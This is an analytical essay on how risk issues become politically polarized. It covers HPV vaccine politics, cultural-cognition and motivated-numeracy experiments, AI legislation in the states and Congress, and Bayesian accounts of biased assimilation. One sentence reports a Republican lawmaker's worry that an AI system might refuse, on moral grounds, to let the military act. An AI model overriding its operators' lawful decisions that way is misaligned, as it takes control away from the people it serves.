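Human papillomavirus (HPV) and hepatitis B both spread through sex and both cause cancer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a vaccine against each for adolescents. States required the hepatitis B vaccine for school enrolment with hardly any opposition. After the HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it for girls, and all but one rejected the idea. In those years, over 90 percent of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine, so parents can't have been objecting simply to vaccinating teenagers against a sexually transmitted disease.

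*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) traces the difference to decisions by Merck, the manufacturer of the HPV vaccine. Merck sought fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to girls, because only women were known to face a serious enough danger (cervical cancer). This gave newspapers and magazines a story about schoolgirls and promiscuity. Merck also funded a national campaign for laws requiring the vaccine, run through Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives knew for its views on sex education and abortion. In Texas, Merck agreed to contribute to the campaign of Governor Rick Perry, a favourite of the same conservatives, and Perry ordered vaccination for school enrolment. Reporters discovered the contributions, and the legislature repealed the order before anyone had received a shot.

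The hepatitis B vaccine drew less political attention. Legislatures had long ago handed decisions about school vaccines to public health boards. Interest groups had little chance of influencing those boards, so they had little reason to campaign. Most parents first heard of the vaccine from a pediatrician they had chosen, whereas many first heard of the HPV vaccine in political news. Groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine as long as legislatures didn't require it, which is probably the best evidence that Merck could have avoided the fight.

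Still, the two cases differ in more than the route. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to child, and boys received the vaccine too, so parents could consent without thinking about a daughter's sex life. Kahan and Landrum wrote before the COVID-19 pandemic, which made vaccination in general more partisan. Researchers can't repeat the 2006 launch under different conditions, but they can vary who makes an argument and measure how people respond.

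### How a division starts in an experiment

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) divided 1,538 American adults into three groups. The first group, of 254, rated the vaccine's risks and benefits without reading any arguments. Another 252 first read an argument for vaccinating all girls and an argument against it, both from unnamed experts. The other 1,032 read the same two arguments with a photograph of each expert and a list of made-up books attributed to each.

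There were four fictional experts, all of them white men, so that race and sex wouldn't affect the result. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. In earlier tests, participants had guessed each expert's answers to the cultural values questions, which gave him a position on the same two-dimensional map as the readers. Any expert could argue for either side. The researchers then calculated how much closer each reader was to the opponent of vaccination than to its supporter:

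affinity = distance to the supporter − distance to the opponent

Readers saw more risk as this number rose, even after the researchers accounted for the readers' own values. The table gives estimated risk ratings, on a four-point scale, for typical members of the two groups that differ most on climate change.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
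| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments from unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each group's expected position argued by an expert who shares its values | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Two experts equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| The same experts with their positions swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

When the experts swapped sides, the gap was no larger than among people who had read nothing, so the content of the arguments alone didn't determine how far apart people ended up. The last three rows are regression predictions rather than averages of people who saw those exact pairings. Values and affinity together explained only 7 percent of the variation in how worried people said they were.

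Opinion can also split when there is no recognizable expert. For *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues asked 1,862 adults in December 2006 about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Over 80 percent had heard little or nothing about it. About 1,500 participants read only a short definition, while about 350 also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medical treatments, and another on possible harms, such as breathing in tiny particles.

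The information raised hierarchical individualists' ratings and lowered egalitarian communitarians', while the overall average barely changed. On a four-point scale where higher numbers mean more benefit than risk, hierarchical individualists who read the information gave an average rating of 2.81, compared with 2.65 among those who hadn't. Egalitarian communitarians who read it averaged 2.57, compared with 2.73 among those who hadn't. The overall average was 2.65 with the information and 2.66 without it.

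In this study, as in earlier surveys, people who knew about nanotechnology viewed it more favorably. Among those familiar with it, 81 percent saw more benefit than risk, compared with 47 percent of everyone else. The earlier surveys had suggested that information would increase support. But the familiar group also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which knowledge of nanotechnology can't explain. They were more individualistic, and that probably made them both curious about the technology and less worried about its risks. Heavy users of AI are also more optimistic about it, possibly because optimists are more likely to choose to use it.

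These effects were small, and Kahan and colleagues warned only that nanotechnology could become a source of public conflict, as nuclear power had. A decade later, it had not. People may be disposed to disagree about a technology for years without a public conflict if no politician or campaign group takes up the issue.

The Zika experiment tested what happens when someone turns a technical risk into a party issue. In April and May 2016, 2,400 American adults each read one of three news stories about the virus, which is carried by mosquitoes and can cause birth defects. All three stories gave the same health advice. One added an environmental group's claim that global warming would spread the virus, and another added an anti-immigration group's claim that immigrants would spread it. The researchers measured worry in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary around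 the average.

With the plain story, egalitarian communitarians were more worried than hierarchical individualists by 0.45. With the global warming story the gap was 0.75, and with the immigration story it reversed, so that hierarchical individualists were more worried by roughly 0.2. The reversal is the stronger result, because the widening from 0.45 to 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.29 and only just exceeds what chance could produce. The widening also came entirely from hierarchical individualists becoming less worried. Campaigners who link a new danger to their existing cause may therefore lose people on the other side without gaining any on their own.

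Both politically loaded stories also left readers slightly worse informed, lowering their scores on a quiz about Zika by 0.12 standard deviations. Readers accepted false statements more readily when being afraid suited their group. This was strongest among people who scored high on science comprehension. However, the stories did not change support for measures against the virus, which nearly everyone favoured. *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* suggests that repeated exposure would eventually divide people on policy too, but the experiment gave each person only one story. Because each loaded story named a campaign group, we also can't tell whether readers reacted to the topic or to the people raising it.

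### Four triggers in state legislatures

State legislators dealt with AI before either party had a settled position on it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed them and traced four AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. It concluded that partisan conflict depends on how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders take part, and which existing policy field they attach the issue to.

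The survey deserves less weight than the case studies. In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 from 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2 percent. Legislators who already cared about AI may have been more likely to reply. The sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a party difference of less than about 18 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

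The effect of how a problem is defined is clearest in Idaho, where a 2019 bill covered software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and some legislators replied that no such bias existed. The sponsor, a Republican, then stressed that nobody could see inside the "black box". The legislature dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept a requirement to open its workings to the public, and passed the bill unanimously. Both parties already had positions on racial bias, an old issue, but neither had one on the new problem of hidden workings.

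In Illinois, agreement between the parties depended on the policy tool. In 2019, a law passed with support from both parties that required companies to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some of these companies to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. In the survey, 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats saw a mild law as a first step and Republicans saw it as a way to prevent a stronger one.

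Two Colorado bills illustrate how stakeholders can influence whether a vote follows party lines. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing or asked for large exemptions, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The following year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and an association of police chiefs favoured a pause on new purchases. Some Republicans voted for it. Businesses don't always turn Republicans against regulation. Companies that insure bail helped to draft the Idaho law because the software threatened their trade.

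An issue can also take on the partisan divisions of the policy field people attach it to. In the survey, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed its benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 percent, and for self-driving vehicles they were almost equal, at 28 and 31 percent. Jacobson and colleagues describe politicians "subsystem shopping", or looking for the policy field where their proposal will meet the least resistance. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which may have kept it from becoming another argument about crime.

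Four laws are too few to separate the effects of four triggers, since the insurance and facial recognition bills differed in witnesses, policy field and the tool they used. The study also left out bills that failed, where partisan conflict might have done the most damage.

### Which triggers are present in national politics

All four triggers had appeared in Congress by late 2026. The parties increasingly define the problem differently. ArcaMax reports that Republicans often describe AI as a race with China and use it to argue for less regulation. Democrats talk more about jobs, chatbots that endanger children and the concentration of wealth. At a House roundtable in April 2026 that Newsday covered, members of both parties were anxious, but about different things. A Virginia Republican worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let the military take lethal action, while an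 Arizona Democrat raised the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran and the technology's effect on the climate.

The main conflict over policy tools is whether the federal government should bar states from regulating AI. House Republicans proposed blocking most state and local rules for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1 in the summer of 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), who oppose the order, argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that it set the party lines for the midterm elections by forcing Republicans to choose between their president and their own states' laws, and by giving Democrats something to oppose.

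In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed national safety rules that would override state laws. Their bill shows that the parties can still cooperate, but it had trouble attracting support. Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, told the Miami Herald that Democrats would have their own framework ready by the end of the year.

AI companies have become conspicuous in politics, and technology executives attended Trump's inauguration. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the news site NOTUS that "AI folks" were putting "a tremendous amount of money" into the 2026 elections. He gave no figure or breakdown by party, though both would matter. Giving mostly to Republicans would make AI look like a Republican cause, while giving to both parties could discourage Democrats from campaigning against the industry.

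The fight over data centres has linked AI to energy and climate policy, on which the parties have long been divided. Senator Alan Armstrong, an Oklahoma Republican, complained that some Democrats put climate change ahead of winning the AI race. If the Zika result also holds for AI, this link could make Republicans who doubt climate warnings more doubtful about AI harms unrelated to the climate.

The most detailed count of where members of Congress stand is NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, published in June 2026. The journalist Anusha Mathur classified 256 members by their bills and public statements. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent of either party held the opposite view. As recently as 2024, a House task force of twelve Republicans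 and twelve Democrats had agreed on 85 recommendations.

Mathur called the sorting subjective, and it probably overstates the split because it includes the old disagreement about regulation. Members who sponsored a bill for more safeguards were likely to count as critical of AI, and members who argued for deregulation as positive. When Mathur asked members whether their labels were right, so many Democrats objected to "critical" that about a dozen moved to "mixed". The only Republican who asked for a change wanted to be listed as very positive. Republicans in Congress seem comfortable being known as supporters of AI, but many Democrats don't yet seem to want to be known as its opponents.

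Some politicians are already trying to make AI a mark of which side a person is on. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants his party to be "on the side of everyday people" and to leave Republicans "on the side of scumbags like David Sacks and Elon Musk", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*. This is very close to the kind of argument that, according to the Zika paper, turns a risk into a badge of membership.

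### Trump's statements, from "hoax" to guardrails

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure about which position is the group's. Trump gave several conflicting cues in the autumn of 2026.

- **September 13.** Trump rejected a slowdown after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to pace itself, but allowed that guardrails could be added, according to Ingham (2026), in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*.
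- **September 14.** Trump dismissed the push for regulation and wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as reported in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).
- **September 19.** In a social media post, Trump listed the campaign against AI among the hoaxes of the "Radical Left Dumocrats", next to the Russia investigation and both impeachments. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, notes that Trump traced the campaign to attacks on data centres.
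- **September 29.** Trump announced an accord with the leaders of AI companies that included internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).
- **Early November.** Trump called the risks manageable and was open to guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). In the same interview Trump offered to work with Democrats, but didn't want regulation to leave the United States a distant second to China, according to 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters story.

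Trump's tone changed more than his policy. He had mentioned guardrails before using the word "hoax" and had ordered some additional oversight of AI companies in June, so this was not a simple reversal, and in November it was still unclear what measures he would accept. But tone matters for group identity. In the September 19 post, Trump told Republicans that worrying about AI was something their opponents did, while in the November interview he gave them permission to worry a little. If Republican voters take their position from Trump, their support for regulation should have risen after the interview, and a poll that repeated an earlier question could check this.

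Trump's influence on politicians is easier to see. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress", and the California Republican Vince Fong called the president the strongest voice on why America needs to lead in AI. Both were describing Congress, though, and voters who don't follow it may not receive the cue.

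### How left- and right-leaning outlets cover AI risks

People who do follow politics often read different news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 7,893 articles about AI's harms that 69 American outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model sorted the harms into seven categories, and a media-rating website supplied each outlet's political leaning.

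| Share of articles that mention the risk (percent) | Left outlets | Right outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Malicious use | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Misinformation | 21.6 | 20.8 |

Right-leaning outlets wrote about discrimination by AI more often than left-leaning ones did, but they meant something different by it. They warned that chatbots favoured left-wing views, and complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Readers of either kind of outlet could conclude that AI is biased and still reject the other side's examples.

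Coverage of safety failures contained no such politicized language. Right-leaning outlets focused on the possibility that AI could cause mass harm or human extinction, while left-leaning ones focused on its unreliability. That doesn't fit the idea that fear of AI catastrophe was a left-wing cause from the start. However, only about 6 percent of the study's articles came from outlets rated as right-leaning, and the sample includes only articles that were free to read and ends before Trump's second term.

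### Republicans who haven't followed the cue

Data centres are the clearest case of Republicans disagreeing with their president. In a September 2026 poll that Stan cites, 47 percent of Republican likely voters opposed building them, though the partisan gap was still large, with 75 percent of Democrats opposed. That same week, Trump called the opposition a Democratic hoax. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that data centre companies had dug their own grave. Sanders and Schneier describe local campaigns in Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina and Michigan that brought together progressives and Trump voters. Most of these people worry about electricity bills or land use, which they can judge without asking what their party thinks. We can therefore infer little from their opposition about how they would react to evidence that an AI model is dangerous.

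Republican politicians who want regulation are better evidence that the party hasn't settled on one position. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has criticized AI forcefully, and none of the Republicans who spoke to Mathur opposed all regulation. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) describes Republican disagreements over whether platforms should be liable for harm to children and how to protect creators whose work AI companies use. Democrats disagree among themselves about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on data centres. The House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A Republican who worries about AI can still find prominent Republicans who agree, which would have been much harder for a Republican worried about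 climate change.

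## Testing whether identity changes how people read evidence

Psychologists test whether identity changes how people read evidence by giving people on both sides of a dispute identical material and comparing how they judge it. Polls can't show this, because Democrats and Republicans who disagree about AI harms may have misread the evidence or just seen different evidence. The best-known experiments took place in the United States and dealt with older disputes such as the death penalty, climate change and gun control.

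### Giving both sides the same studies

In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper published a widely cited experiment on capital punishment. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 who had strong, consistent opinions, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't.

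One study tracked murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so if supporters of the death penalty preferred the study that found deterrence, it couldn't be because they preferred its method.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure. Students first saw a card with one study's result and rated how much it had changed their opinion, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's method and some criticisms of it, rated how well conducted and how convincing it was, and wrote a short explanation. After that, they rated the change in their opinion again and repeated the steps with the other study. The table gives the average ratings of how convincing the studies were, also from −8 to 8.

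| Study's conclusion | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The death penalty deters murder | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| The death penalty doesn't deter murder | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, which Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. Opponents weren't impressed even by the study on their own side, so their bias lay in judging the other study more harshly. According to Edwards (1996), Lord and colleagues explained biased assimilation by proposing that people take arguments they agree with at face value and scrutinize the rest.

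The students' reports of how their opinions changed fit this explanation. Opponents of the death penalty reported moving 0.4 points toward supporting it when they had seen only the card stating that it deters murder. After reading the details and criticisms of the same study, they reported that it had moved them 0.9 points the other way. The details apparently gave them something to object to. Everyone read the same mixed evidence, but over the whole experiment supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points less favourable, a divergence psychologists call attitude polarization.

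The students' ratings of the studies are better evidence than their reports of changed opinions. They had to estimate how far their own views had moved, which people may not do well, and no comparison group read something else. Guess and Coppock obtained much the same ratings from 118 people in 2014 but dispute that the evidence polarized anyone. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao found that polarization after mixed evidence was real but infrequent. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (2016), Benoît and Dubra argue that even people who evaluate evidence without bias can polarize.

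The experiment also has little to do with groups. Lord and colleagues selected students for their opinions about capital punishment, and a student could hold a strong opinion without identifying with a group that shares it. To test for identity-protective cognition, researchers have to classify people by something broader than their view of the issue.

### Changing what the expert concludes

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) classified about 1,500 American adults on the two scales of cultural values. Participants imagined that a friend was trying to make up their mind about climate change, nuclear waste disposal, or laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The friend planned to read a book on the subject and wanted to know whether its author seemed a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

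The fictional author had a doctorate from one elite university, taught at another, and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read an excerpt in which he presented the risk either as high and well established or as low and uncertain. His credentials were the same in both versions, so participants who judged him fairly on credentials alone would have rated him the same either way.

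When the author wrote that climate change was a serious risk, 88 percent of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, compared with 23 percent of hierarchical individualists. When he wrote that the risk was uncertain, hierarchical individualists were more willing than egalitarian communitarians to accept him. The researchers' statistical model, which compares people well toward the ends of both scales, estimated the gap at 72 percentage points when he called the risk serious and 54 when he called it uncertain. The gaps were about 60 points for concealed handguns, whichever position he took, and roughly 20 to 30 points for nuclear waste.

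In the HPV vaccine experiment, readers could tell what kind of person each expert was from his photograph and his other books. In this experiment, they knew little about each expert except his credentials and his conclusion, and many discounted his credentials because of his conclusion.

This could distort what a person thinks scientists believe. Suppose that 75 of 100 scientists think a technology is dangerous and 25 think it is safe. A sceptical reader accepts 23 percent of the first group as experts and, say, 80 percent of the second. That leaves about 17 experts who think it is dangerous and 20 who think it is safe, so a three-to-one majority looks like a narrow minority. If the true split were 97 to 3, the same reader would count about 22 experts against 2, still a clear majority. Selective acceptance can therefore hide a moderate consensus, but to miss an overwhelming one the reader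 would also have to hear far more often from the dissenters. On most questions about AI harms, experts are closer to a moderate consensus at best.

One could defend the participants by arguing that a scientist's conclusions are relevant to his competence. Most people would think less of an astronomer who announced that the sun goes around the earth, even if a good university employed him. Participants who were already confident in their views on climate change might have judged the fictional author in the same way. There is no correct amount that a conclusion should count against a person's credentials, so the experiment can't show that either side made a mistake.

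### A table with one correct reading

The "motivated numeracy" experiment, which Kahan and colleagues ran in 2013, avoids this difficulty by asking a question that has a correct answer. Participants read that medical researchers had developed a new cream for skin rashes and had tested it on one group of patients while another group went without. Rashes sometimes get better or worse on their own, the instructions added. The participants then saw the number of patients whose rash had improved or worsened after two weeks, and had to choose whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. One version had these numbers, to which the last two columns add the totals and percentages:

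| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 84% |

The improvement rates are:

- with the cream, 223 ÷ 298 = 0.748
- without the cream, 107 ÷ 128 = 0.836

Patients did better without the cream. Mother Jones' *Science Confirms* (2013) gives the ratio of patients who improved to those who got worse as about three to one with the cream and about five to one without it.

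Most people don't work out the rates. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Numbers Get Politicized* explains the two tempting shortcuts. One is to look only at the top row, where 223 is much larger than 75, and conclude that the cream works, which ignores the patients who improved without it. The other is to compare 223 with 107 and conclude that the cream helped more people. But more than twice as many patients used the cream as didn't, so more of them would have improved even if it did nothing.

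Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer. Across all versions of the problem, 59 percent of participants got it wrong. Random guessing between the two answers would have produced an error rate of about 50 percent, so the shortcuts must have misled participants.

In a second version, the researchers swapped the column headings but left the four numbers in place, so 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream got worse, as did 107 of the 128 who didn't. The cream therefore helped, since 75 percent of its users got worse compared with 84 percent of the others. The arithmetic is just as hard and both shortcuts still fail, but the correct answer is reversed.

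### Relabelling the table as gun control

Two further versions used the same numbers for cities instead of patients. One row was for cities that had recently banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the other was for cities that hadn't. The columns showed how many cities in each group had a decrease in crime and how many had an increase. Participants had to choose which result was more likely in the cities with a ban.

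When the left column was labelled "decrease in crime", crime fell in 75 percent of cities with a ban and 84 percent of cities without one, which is evidence against the ban. When that column was labelled "increase in crime", the same percentages showed where crime rose, which is evidence for the ban. The researchers gave each participant only one of the four versions.

Swapping the headings lets researchers separate bias from two other explanations. If Republicans were worse at this kind of arithmetic, they would do worse than Democrats under either pair of headings. If people found crime statistics harder than medical ones, both parties would do worse on the ban than on the skin cream. If people are biased, Democrats should do better when the correct answer is that the ban works, and Republicans should do better when the correct answer is that it fails. Researchers can use the same method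 for any disputed risk if they can reverse a result without changing anything else about the evidence.

The polling firm YouGov recruited the sample of 1,111 American adults in April and May 2013. Kahan and colleagues combined party and ideology into one scale and measured numeracy with nine word problems. Some of these test whether people check an answer that comes easily. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The average participant solved 3.7 of the nine problems, and about a tenth solved seven or more.

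Kahan and colleagues published their full regression in a working paper. The table below applies it to a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican, each one standard deviation from the average on the political scale. "Less numerate" means solving three problems and "more numerate" means solving seven. The figures are the predicted chances, in percent, of reading the data correctly.

| What the data supported | Less numerate Democrat | Less numerate Republican | More numerate Democrat | More numerate Republican |
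| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cream helped | 37 | 34 | 66 | 63 |
| The cream made rashes worse | 26 | 26 | 66 | 60 |
| The ban reduced crime | 40 | 19 | 72 | 20 |
| The ban increased crime | 35 | 63 | 46 | 86 |

Numeracy made a large difference to how well people read the skin cream table, and party made almost none. With the gun ban table, more numerate Republicans had an 86 percent chance of reading it correctly when the data showed that the ban failed, and a 20 percent chance when the data showed that it worked. More numerate Democrats did better when the data showed that the ban worked, with a 72 percent chance compared with 46 percent when it failed.

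Republicans' accuracy differed by 66 points between the two versions and Democrats' by only 26, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Republicans were more biased. People of average politics also did better when the ban increased crime, by about 26 points, which Kahan and colleagues hadn't expected. They suggest that many people of all outlooks thought a ban wouldn't work. The answer Republicans welcomed was also the easier one for people in general, while Democrats welcomed the harder one.

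A little algebra separates the two effects. Let *b* be the advantage a person gets when the correct answer suits their politics, and let *e* be the advantage everyone gets when the correct answer is that the ban increased crime. Then, for the more numerate participants:

- Republicans: *b* + *e* = 86 − 20 = 66
- Democrats: *b* − *e* = 72 − 46 = 26

Adding the two equations gives 2*b* = 92, so *b* is 46 points and *e* is 20. For less numerate people, the same calculation gives a *b* of about 25 and an *e* of about 20. Both calculations assume that *b* is the same for both parties, which the experiment can't test. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of bias in the two parties together, but doesn't show which was more biased.

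The gun problem differs from the skin-cream problem in more than its labels. Researchers had divided the patients into groups, whereas the cities had decided whether to ban concealed handguns. A careful reader might hesitate to blame the ban for a rise in crime, because cities with growing crime could be the ones that pass such laws. The difference between 75 and 84 percent is also only just larger than chance would produce with so few cases. But participants only had to say which outcome was more likely in the cities with a ban, and these doubts apply equally under both pairs of headings. They could lower accuracy on the gun problem in general without making each party do better when the correct answer was the one it liked.

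### Whether the most numerate were the most divided

The experiment is best known for finding that politics made a larger difference to the answers of more numerate people. Among less numerate people, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points (±10) more likely to find it than those whose politics it contradicted. Among the more numerate, the difference was 45 points (±14). If poor reasoning with numbers caused the division, the difference should have been smaller among the more numerate.

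It grew because numeracy helped people mainly when they liked the correct answer. When the table showed that the ban worked, more numerate Democrats were 32 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to read it correctly. When it showed that the ban failed, more numerate Republicans had a 21-point advantage over less numerate ones. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the advantage was only 11 points for Democrats and 3 for Republicans, and either figure could be due to chance.

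Kahan and colleagues explain this by when people stop thinking. If the shortcut suggests that the ban reduced crime, a Democrat has the answer they hoped for and no reason to look further. If it suggests that the ban failed, the Democrat becomes suspicious and checks, but only someone who is good with numbers will find the mistake. This explains why less numerate Democrats had only a 40 percent chance of being right when the table showed that the ban worked. If people had simply ignored the numbers and given their party's answer, these Democrats would have done as well as more numerate ones.

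The evidence that numeracy widens the division is weaker than the evidence that there was a division. The 20-point increase, from 25 to 45, has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could be as small as 4. The estimate also depends heavily on a few people. A tenth of the sample is about 111 participants, which leaves fewer than 30 for each version of the problem before dividing them by party.

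People were randomly assigned a table, but their numeracy wasn't randomly assigned. People who are good with numbers may also follow politics more closely and know better what their party thinks about guns, so political knowledge could have widened the gap. The stop-or-check explanation would also apply to someone who had no group to protect and just expected the ban to succeed, since people tend to check results that surprise them. The 20-point advantage everyone got when the ban failed suggests that expectations do affect how people read a table. Experiments such as *Overcoming ideology consistent biases* have since reused the problem, so the numeracy result doesn't have to rest on one sample.

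Kahan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Kahan that used no table of numbers. Participants who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test, which uses problems like the one about the bat and the ball, were more inclined than low scorers to credit evidence when it favoured their political side. This makes it less likely that the numeracy result is a quirk of one arithmetic problem, though reflectiveness, like numeracy, is a trait participants already had rather than one the experiment assigned.

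### Why the climate survey is weaker evidence

In the 2012 climate survey, Kahan and colleagues found that hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians were further apart when they knew more science and had better numeracy. This is consistent with the experiment, and people often cite the two together, but we can learn much less from the survey about how people read evidence.

The study gave participants no evidence to read, so their ratings of the risk reflected years of news, conversation and schooling, which may have differed between the two groups.

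The survey also compares people who differ in many ways besides their science scores. Those with high scores tend to have more education, and may live and work among people who share their values, which would expose them to more one-sided arguments. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. The numeracy experiment assigned headings at random, so Republicans who saw data showing that the ban worked should have been otherwise similar to Republicans who saw data showing that it failed.

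The gap could also be narrower among people with low scores because more of them answer surveys carelessly or misunderstand the questions. Their answers about both values and climate would then contain more random error, which would make the groups look more alike even if their real opinions were just as divided as those of high scorers. The skin-cream problem helps to rule this out in the experiment. More numerate people read the table more accurately, but this didn't produce a party gap when the subject was a rash.

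The correlations were also small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. Here, ability accounted for about 1.4 percent of the variation in concern among hierarchical individualists and about 0.6 percent among egalitarian communitarians.

The survey has the advantage of measuring opinions people really held about a risk they had heard of for years. The experiment measured how people interpreted an invented table in a few minutes, and someone who misreads one table might still change their mind after seeing ten. An experiment can show that a bias exists, but we need something like the survey to find out whether opinion in the country matches what we would expect from the bias.

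## Telling bias apart from different starting beliefs

Two people can rate the same evidence differently even if neither wants to protect a group. One may have started with stronger doubts about the claim or may trust the source less. An experiment that records only the ratings can't distinguish these people from someone whose loyalties have affected their judgment. Little and Nunnari (2025) note in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that researchers have known about this problem since at least 1993. It affects most of the experiments in the previous section.

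### Two readers who agree about the evidence

Suppose a study finds that an AI tutor harms students' learning. Before reading it, Nora thinks there is an 80 percent chance that such tutors do harm, and Sam thinks there is a 20 percent chance. They agree that the finding is three times as probable if the tutors do harm as if they don't, so both apply a likelihood ratio of 3:

- Nora: 4 to 1 × 3 = 12 to 1, or about 92 percent
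- Sam: 1 to 4 × 3 = 3 to 4, or about 43 percent

Sam and Nora both gave the study its full weight, and they are still 49 points apart. Sam moved 23 points and Nora only 12, because she had less room to move. So a researcher can't tell who gave the study more weight just by comparing how far each moved.

People who judge evidence fairly can end up further apart after reading it. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, describes an imaginary experiment in which three Democrats and three Republicans read a study supporting human-caused climate change. All six give the study a likelihood ratio of 3. Two of the Republicans had already read it and taken it into account, so they are right to leave their beliefs unchanged. The third is so doubtful that a correct revision raises their belief in human-caused climate change only from 1 percent to 3 percent. The study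 is new to all three Democrats, and one of them goes from 33 percent to 60 percent. The average gap between the parties grows from 38 percentage points to about 55, though nobody has misjudged the evidence.

Kahan believes political bias is real and offers the example as a warning about badly designed experiments. *Key Insight*, from the Cultural Cognition Project, makes the same criticism of studies that treat people's failure to change their minds as proof of bias.

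### When a reader distrusts the source

Now suppose that a campaign group published the study of AI tutors. An honest group would have a 60 percent chance of reporting harm if the tutors were harmful and a 20 percent chance if they weren't, which gives the ratio of 3. But Sam thinks there is an 80 percent chance that this group would report harm whatever it found. For Sam, the chances of seeing such a report are:

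- if the tutors are harmful: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.92
- if they are not: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84

Dividing 0.92 by 0.84 gives a ratio of about 1.1, so Sam goes from 20 percent to only about 22. If Nora trusts the campaign group and goes to 92 percent, the gap between them grows from 60 points to 70. Sam has almost ignored the study, as a reader protecting a group would, but this is the correct response if Sam is right about the campaign group.

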